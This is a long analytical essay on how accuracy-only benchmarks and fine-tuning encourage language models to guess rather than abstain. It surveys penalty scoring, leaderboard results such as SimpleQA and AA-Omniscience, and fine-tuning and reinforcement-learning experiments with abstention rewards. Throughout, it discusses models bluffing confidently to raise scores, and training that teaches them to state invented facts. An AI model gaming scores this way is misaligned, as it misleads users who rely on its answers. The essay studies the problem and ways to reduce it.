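Most benchmark scores reward guessing over abstaining. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues think this helps explain why hallucinations persist after post-training. Their arithmetic is sound, but their evidence doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from this scoring.

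### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering adds p points on average and abstaining adds none, so answering raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always names a date will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that abstains on every question and scores zero.

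Kalai and colleagues prove that when a question is graded right or wrong, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. An abstention scores 0, while at least one other response scores 1, whatever the correct answer is. Since the model has only finitely many responses to choose from, at least one of them must have some chance of being right, and so an expected score above 0. They point out in the preprint that access to a search engine doesn't change this, because a guess still beats an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful.

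The traditional remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
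|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at 67 per cent. The *Nature* article has the correct figure of 3.

Awarding t points for an abstention, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct. Several exams for people have used one method or the other, including earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an average score of zero.

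Unlike cross-entropy, accuracy doesn't penalise a model for being certain of a wrong birthday, but neither measure encourages it to abstain more often when it doesn't know the answer. A penalty for wrong answers encourages this. A calibrated model can already estimate how likely it is to be right, so it can abstain when that estimate is too low to justify risking the penalty.

### Ten popular benchmarks

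In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how the ten benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards score abstentions. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". GPQA and MMLU-Pro, for example, are multiple-choice exams with no option to abstain. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, a response that the model cannot solve a problem gets the same score as a faulty solution.

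The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several other benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark wrong answers correct, which slightly raises the average score from bluffing.

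Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, measures calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the gap between the confidence a model states and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain why it cannot replace a measure of hallucination. A model that always stated 0 per cent confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the largest possible error if they were all correct.

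The survey shows that the incentive is widespread, but it probably matters more on some benchmarks than on others. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and practice at that seems unlikely to make a model invent birthdays. Some benchmarks outside the ten do reward abstention. For example, the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes a question that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

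### Nearly equal accuracy, very different errors

SimpleQA, one of the sets of factual questions on which Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models, shows how much accuracy can hide. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

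The older o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order, with o4-mini scoring 16.5 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini 19.4. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.04 points. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 4 per cent.

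For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found accuracies of 20.6 per cent for o4-mini and 16.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini. They then added a note to each question saying that only correct answers would receive credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2. It had scored lower without the note only because it abstained more often.

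GPT-5-mini also appears to have chosen well when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was wrong on about nine in ten of the questions it had previously declined.

### Stating the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that examiners state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another, but if each question states its penalty, a single model can do well under all of them by changing how often it abstains.

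In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The next table gives the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The figures for wrong and missing answers are calculated from the scores with and without a penalty, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

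| Model | Right, alone → with check | Wrong, alone → with check | No answer, alone → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. But when the same answers are scored with a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raises every model's score, for example from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok 4.

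When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every score, with or without a penalty:

| Model | No penalty, alone → with check | Penalty of 1, alone → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The improvement without a penalty came from a different method, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the question included an instruction never to abstain, the program had the model choose the better of its two answers. A developer could do the same when the scoring is unstated, and would presumably gain a little accuracy too. Abstaining still lowers accuracy when errors carry no penalty, whether or not the question states the scoring.

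Stating the penalty also helped the models without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

The models still did not abstain often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. Under the stated rule, answering at a penalty of 3 was worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right. The models were therefore overconfident even when told the penalty for an error.

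### Did leaderboards cause the errors?

The experiment shows which method a developer would choose under each score. It does not show that developers made such choices, or that current models would hallucinate less if developers had used other scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores at every stage, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they do not trace any model's errors to such a decision. In OpenAI's announcement, they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

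Some of Kalai and colleagues' own results suggest that the pressure to guess is not decisive. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Without any instruction about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about one in a hundred. Their developers face the same public leaderboards, so a difference this large must have other causes, such as how each company trains its models. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early chatbots, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though accuracy remained the usual score.

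Better scoring rules would not remove the pressure to guess that comes from pretraining, because a base model guesses at missing facts before anyone has tested it. They could only make developers more willing to adopt methods that correct this afterwards. A stronger test of whether scoring rules cause hallucination would train copies of the same model under different rules and compare how often they invent facts.

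### How often should a model abstain?

Frequent abstention also deprives users of some right answers. With the consistency check, Grok 4 left almost half of the questions unanswered. In every hundred questions, it gave 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. Someone who acts on answers without checking them should welcome that exchange, but someone who can verify an answer in a few seconds might prefer the guesses. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

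In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, any penalty for a wrong answer fits this ranking. With a penalty of 0.01 points, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 1 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 100 points, only when it is more than about 99 per cent sure.

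Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which limits what open rubrics can achieve. A model could score highly by following every stated rule and still guess when a question states no rule, which is the case for nearly all real questions. GPT-5 and Grok 4 already show some of this behaviour. They answered at least 93 per cent of the questions when nobody mentioned scoring, but became more cautious when the question named a penalty. A benchmark with an unstated penalty tests models under more realistic conditions, but its designers have to choose the penalty for all users.

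Dividing responses into right, wrong and missing also ignores useful answers in between. A grader who expects an exact date would give no credit to "sometime in autumn", which may be true and helpful, or to "September 30", which may be a bluff. Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to recognise hedged answers such as "I would guess", but they use three categories for simplicity.

### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

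In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that penalises errors. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models must answer from memory, without a search engine. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty.

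The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score only when a model's confidence is above 50 per cent. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 had higher accuracy, 39 per cent against Claude's 36, but got about half of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

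A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless call the penalty harsh and suggest that a future version could halve it. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26 per cent and an accuracy of 16 per cent. It therefore gave wrong answers to 22 per cent of all questions (26 per cent of the remaining 84 per cent), more than it answered correctly.

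A model with very little knowledge can also achieve a low rate by abstaining. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 per cent. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues give a similar example of a question asked in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily abstain, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

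Scores on the original questions rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 shortly after the launch, mainly through higher accuracy. The highest accuracy was 57 per cent in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first. By September it was 67 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, 44. Much of the progress therefore came from models knowing more of the answers.

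In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version of its benchmark, after removing questions that had become too easy to separate one model from another. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the main score with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but given its score, it must be wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 per cent, which together with its score implies that it is right on about 59 per cent of the questions and wrong on only about 5 per cent.

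Two of the strongest models of late 2026, Fable and Carbon, still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Fable would beat Carbon by about nine points on plain accuracy, but when Fable doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about 69 per cent of the time rather than abstaining. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about 17 for Carbon and about −130 for Fable, although both models might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

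Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4 per cent. But its main score is not among the top three, so its accuracy must be below 50 per cent. A user who relied on its memory would rarely get a false answer, but would get no complete answer to at least half of these difficult questions.

Penalties for guessing have also begun to affect general rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its overall index combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 per cent. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, and declines the rest. Answering a few more would lower its score unless each answer had more than about a two-in-three chance of being right.

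But four of the index's other benchmarks, which together make up 45 per cent of it, give credit only for a correct answer or for work that passes its tests. One of them is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which still scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention.

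## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to the pressure?

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pressure to guess because it also uses maximum likelihood, only on a smaller set of texts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the pressure or remove most of it, depending on the reward for "I don't know". In some recent experiments, rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer cut false answers by more than half, with the loss of few correct ones. This works only to the extent that the model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

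### Imitating people who know more

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and continue training the base model on them. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, now for the answer given the question, so the model still learns to cover whatever the people who wrote the answers might write. Those people may know things that the model doesn't, and Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, worked out what follows. Let h stand for something the writer knows and the model cannot see, such as a stranger's birthday. The best imitation of the writer is then

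q(answer) = Σ q(answer | h) q(h)

where the sum runs over everything h might be. Drawing an answer from this distribution is the same as guessing h and then writing as confidently as somebody who had looked it up.

The mismatch can also occur when the model knows more than the writer. The model will then imitate the writer's ignorance and ask for information it doesn't need. Gao points out that the problem isn't limited to facts. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, how often a model uses it should depend on the model's own skill at mental arithmetic, but a model that imitates a person will use it as often as that person does.

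John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument well known in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he pictured a base model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning how to use it. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the store contains "Sci-Fi", the model learns to output a fact it has stored. But if the example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the store doesn't contain "Solo", the correct training answer teaches the model to make things up. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts.

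Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. When a model is trained on a question whose answer it doesn't know, it may simply memorise the pair, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to produce something that looks like an answer. Developers can't leave such questions out, because they don't know which facts the model has. Goldberg concludes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie", and that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. From the scores, the model also learns which answers are bad. Labels for invalid strings gave generators a similar advantage in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues.

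Some readers were not convinced by Goldberg's essay. One pointed to OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination and further reinforcement learning increased it. Another reader replied that the increase appeared only in the largest model. A different objection was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a network's parameters, so the model could just add "Solo" to its stored knowledge. Fine-tuning would then resemble pretraining, which the reader assumed doesn't teach models to lie. If the theorems on calibrated models are right, that assumption is wrong, because models start guessing during pretraining.

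### Tests with unfamiliar facts

To test the argument, researchers first have to find out which facts a model has learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2-S answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

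The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm to that accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts and had become worse at other questions. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the model had reliably known before fine-tuning was 95.6 per cent at the early stop and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on questions of a different kind from those in the training set.

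Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a training set where half of the facts were unknown, this changed the results at the early stop as follows (the shares of all questions come from multiplying accuracy by the share answered):

| Label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
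| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Apart from this last test, the experiments do not show whether fine-tuning makes a model more willing to guess, because the model answered every question. Schulman's claim is about facts the model never learned, whereas a fall in accuracy in these experiments means that it lost facts it once had.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to that claim, using the open model Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model that struggles to learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by giving them all the mixture of responses that fits them best on average. They call this mixture an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it for unfamiliar questions after training. Under maximum likelihood, the blind guess for birthdays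 is the spread of probability over 365 dates described earlier.

In a multiple-choice test, Kang and colleagues made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question. As new questions became less familiar, the model moved towards an even split between B and C, though it still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones. They also compared three ways of labelling a training set of trivia questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Abstentions in the training text therefore help if developers put them where the particular model being trained lacks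 the answer, a point the theorem of Kalai and colleagues had left open.

The loss of known facts seems to have a separate cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment on newer open Qwen and Llama models. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

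Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Learning a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million about the places with codes lowered it by 4 points at most. Names that were partly code had an effect in between, and accuracy fell further when the model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities. They explain this by interference. The network stores similar names in overlapping ways, so an update that places Bergadena in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which newly learned answers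 become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues count these results against Schulman's explanation, since the codes gave the model as many unfamiliar answers as the names did. But they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. A habit of guessing would show mainly on questions the model could never answer, which is where Kang and colleagues found it, so both effects can be real.

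Interference is fairly easy to prevent. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty, the forward KL from a frozen earlier copy of the model to the current one, which cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. In fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the penalty reduced that loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Mass-covering helps here because the penalty is largest when the model drops an answer it used to give. But the frozen copy guesses at strangers' birthdays, and a model that stays close to it will keep guessing too.

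### What the reward changes

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus β KL(q||q₀), a penalty that, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, punishes the model for putting probability where the starting model q₀ would not. The best possible model is the one given earlier, q\*(x) = q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. To see why, solve that formula for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

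β log Z − β KL(q||q\*)

Training cannot change Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when q equals q\*.

Suppose the starting model answers half of a group of questions and abstains on the rest, and 30 per cent of its answers are right. It can't tell which ones, so training can change only how often it answers, and what matters is the average reward for answering. With β = 0.1, the odds of answering are multiplied by exp(average reward/0.1), if abstaining earns nothing:

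| Reward | Average for answering | Questions answered | False answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 35% |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.3 | 95% | 67% |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | −0.4 | 2% | 1% |

The same algorithm, with the same β, nearly doubles the false answers under a right-or-wrong reward and almost eliminates them when an error loses a point. Gao writes that reinforcement learning encourages calibration because an overconfident model receives less reward. The table shows that this is true only if a wrong answer receives less reward than an abstention. Goldberg's claim that made-up answers will lose out in the long run depends on the same condition.

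Kang and colleagues saw this difference in Llama 2. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

The KL penalty can also preserve a habit of guessing. If the starting model abstains only once in 10,000 responses, it still answers 99.5 per cent of the questions under the reward in the last row of the table. A smaller β would allow a larger change, but it would also let the model drift in other ways. Gao noted that the usual KL penalty hinders improvements in calibration as much as any other change. Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if it never does so. He suggests supervised training on some abstentions before reinforcement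 learning. In his talk, Schulman also proposed using fine-tuning to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when.

### Experiments that reward abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewards on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each question, the training method samples a group of responses from the model and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group consists of one abstention and one false answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *TruthRL* instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the abstention becomes more likely.

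They say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but by their formula this happens only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, in a group with three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention scores above the average. This agrees with the 50 per cent confidence threshold that a one-point penalty implies.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B without a search engine, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The share of questions without an answer is 100% minus the shares answered correctly and incorrectly.

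| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model, only a prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" on questions it always got wrong | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1/0/−1 reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

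After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model stopped abstaining and made more errors, as Schulman would have predicted. Its error rate rose by 22 points. It also gave fewer correct answers, which may be due to the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe.

For every hundred questions, Llama trained with the 1/0/−1 reward gave 33 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer than the prompted model. Compared with Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward, it gave 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same comparison between rewards showed 58 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. When Llama could read retrieved documents, the 1/0/−1 reward reduced wrong answers from 54.1 per cent with prompting to 18.8 per cent and raised right answers from 37.7 to 44.4 per cent.

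The trained models still guessed too often where their knowledge was weakest. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama without documents abstained on three quarters of the questions, but about two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong. It would have received a higher training reward by declining every question.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen early in training with a fixed 1/0/−1 reward. Most of the groups that influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores above the group's average and becomes more common. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are all equal and the model can't learn from that group. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this on most question sets, since Llama still answered about half of the questions, but it remains a risk for a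 model that starts with few right answers.

Developers can adjust the balance by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It also finds that supervised training on abstentions before reinforcement learning can help a model abstain when it should, if done carefully. This supports Goldberg's suggestion.

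An alternative is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, which suits users who would rather have a hedged guess than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and the program subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

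p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence c equals its chance of being right p. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30 per cent confidence, and −0.27 if it states 90 per cent. Because p² is never negative, this reward doesn't teach a model to abstain when abstaining earns zero. If asked for a stranger's birthday, the model would still give a date, but it would add that the date is almost certainly wrong.

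### Can a model tell what it does not know?

All of these rewards need some signal inside the model that separates questions it can answer from questions it can't. Suppose its answers are right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the other half. As before, it starts by answering half of each kind, β is 0.1 and an error costs a point. If the two kinds look alike to the model, the average reward for answering is zero and training changes nothing. If it can tell them apart, it learns to answer nearly all of one kind and almost none of the other:

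| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the questions apart | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Can tell them apart | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The model abstains equally often in both cases, so the abstention rate alone doesn't show whether training has worked.

There is good evidence that models have an internal signal of whether they know an answer, at least for short questions. Kang and colleagues tested their models on new questions, so the model that learned to abstain on unfamiliar subjects must have recognised that they were unfamiliar rather than memorised a list of them. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detect hallucinations from the network's internal state, from its token probabilities or from its replies to follow-up questions. They consider this consistent with their theorem, because even an ideal model that could recognise its own guesses would still write them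 if its goal were to predict text. Schulman also thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question.

Training for accuracy can make the signal harder to use. Wei and colleagues found that, before such training, Llama hallucinated less and abstained more when they took the most common of several responses. After fine-tuning on correct answers, or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model almost never abstained, however many responses they sampled, and taking the most common one did little to reduce its errors.

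The signal also has limits. In a preliminary comparison, Gekhman and colleagues found that asking PaLM 2-S whether an answer was true identified unknown facts less well than checking whether the model ever produced that answer when sampled. Sampling can also mislead, because models sometimes store facts that they fail to produce when asked. A model trained to abstain on those facts would withhold answers that a better prompt might have brought out. In Guo and Li's theorem, a model with too little memory gives some false claims the same confidence as true ones, and no reward for abstention could separate the two.

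Long answers are also hard to score because they usually mix true and false claims. Developers often score them with a reward model, a second network trained to rate responses, which may also lack the relevant facts. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models on data whose unfamiliar examples were all true, the models later rated unfamiliar false claims as true. Overrating such claims did more harm than underrating them. Reward models they designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries. The reward models OpenAI used in 2023 had another weakness, according to Schulman. They learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much better it was.

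### Two readings of lost calibration

Post-training tends to make models less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a consequence of reducing falsehoods, since by their theorem a calibrated model must invent facts. Another interpretation is that post-trained models are simply overconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for many of them. The two interpretations concern different kinds of calibration.

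The theorem compares how often the model states each claim with how often the source does. The earlier table of 80 birthdays fails this comparison because it gives no date for the other 20 people, but it isn't overconfident, since every date it gives is right. A model can therefore fail the comparison, as the theorem requires if it is to avoid hallucinating, while its confidence in each answer remains accurate.

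Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if it never abstains. Suppose a model answers the earlier question by sampling the three possible answers in proportion to their chances of being right, which are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.1 raises the share of the most likely answer from 60 to 97 per cent. False answers fall from 54 to 41 per cent, but the test of Nakkiran and colleagues would now record 97 per cent confidence in an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. In this case the model becomes more truthful as it becomes less calibrated, because it concentrates on its best guess. If it had initially abstained on many such questions, the same reward would also have taught it to answer them, and its false answers could have risen overall, as they did for Llama in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

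The GPT-4 plots that Kalai and Vempala cite fit overconfidence better than they fit a loss of calibration from abstaining, because they come from a multiple-choice test in which declining to answer plays no part. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the plots do not show the kind of calibration their theorem uses. Their reading may still be right about free text, but showing this would require measuring a model's calibration over individual claims before and after it learned to make fewer false statements by abstaining more.
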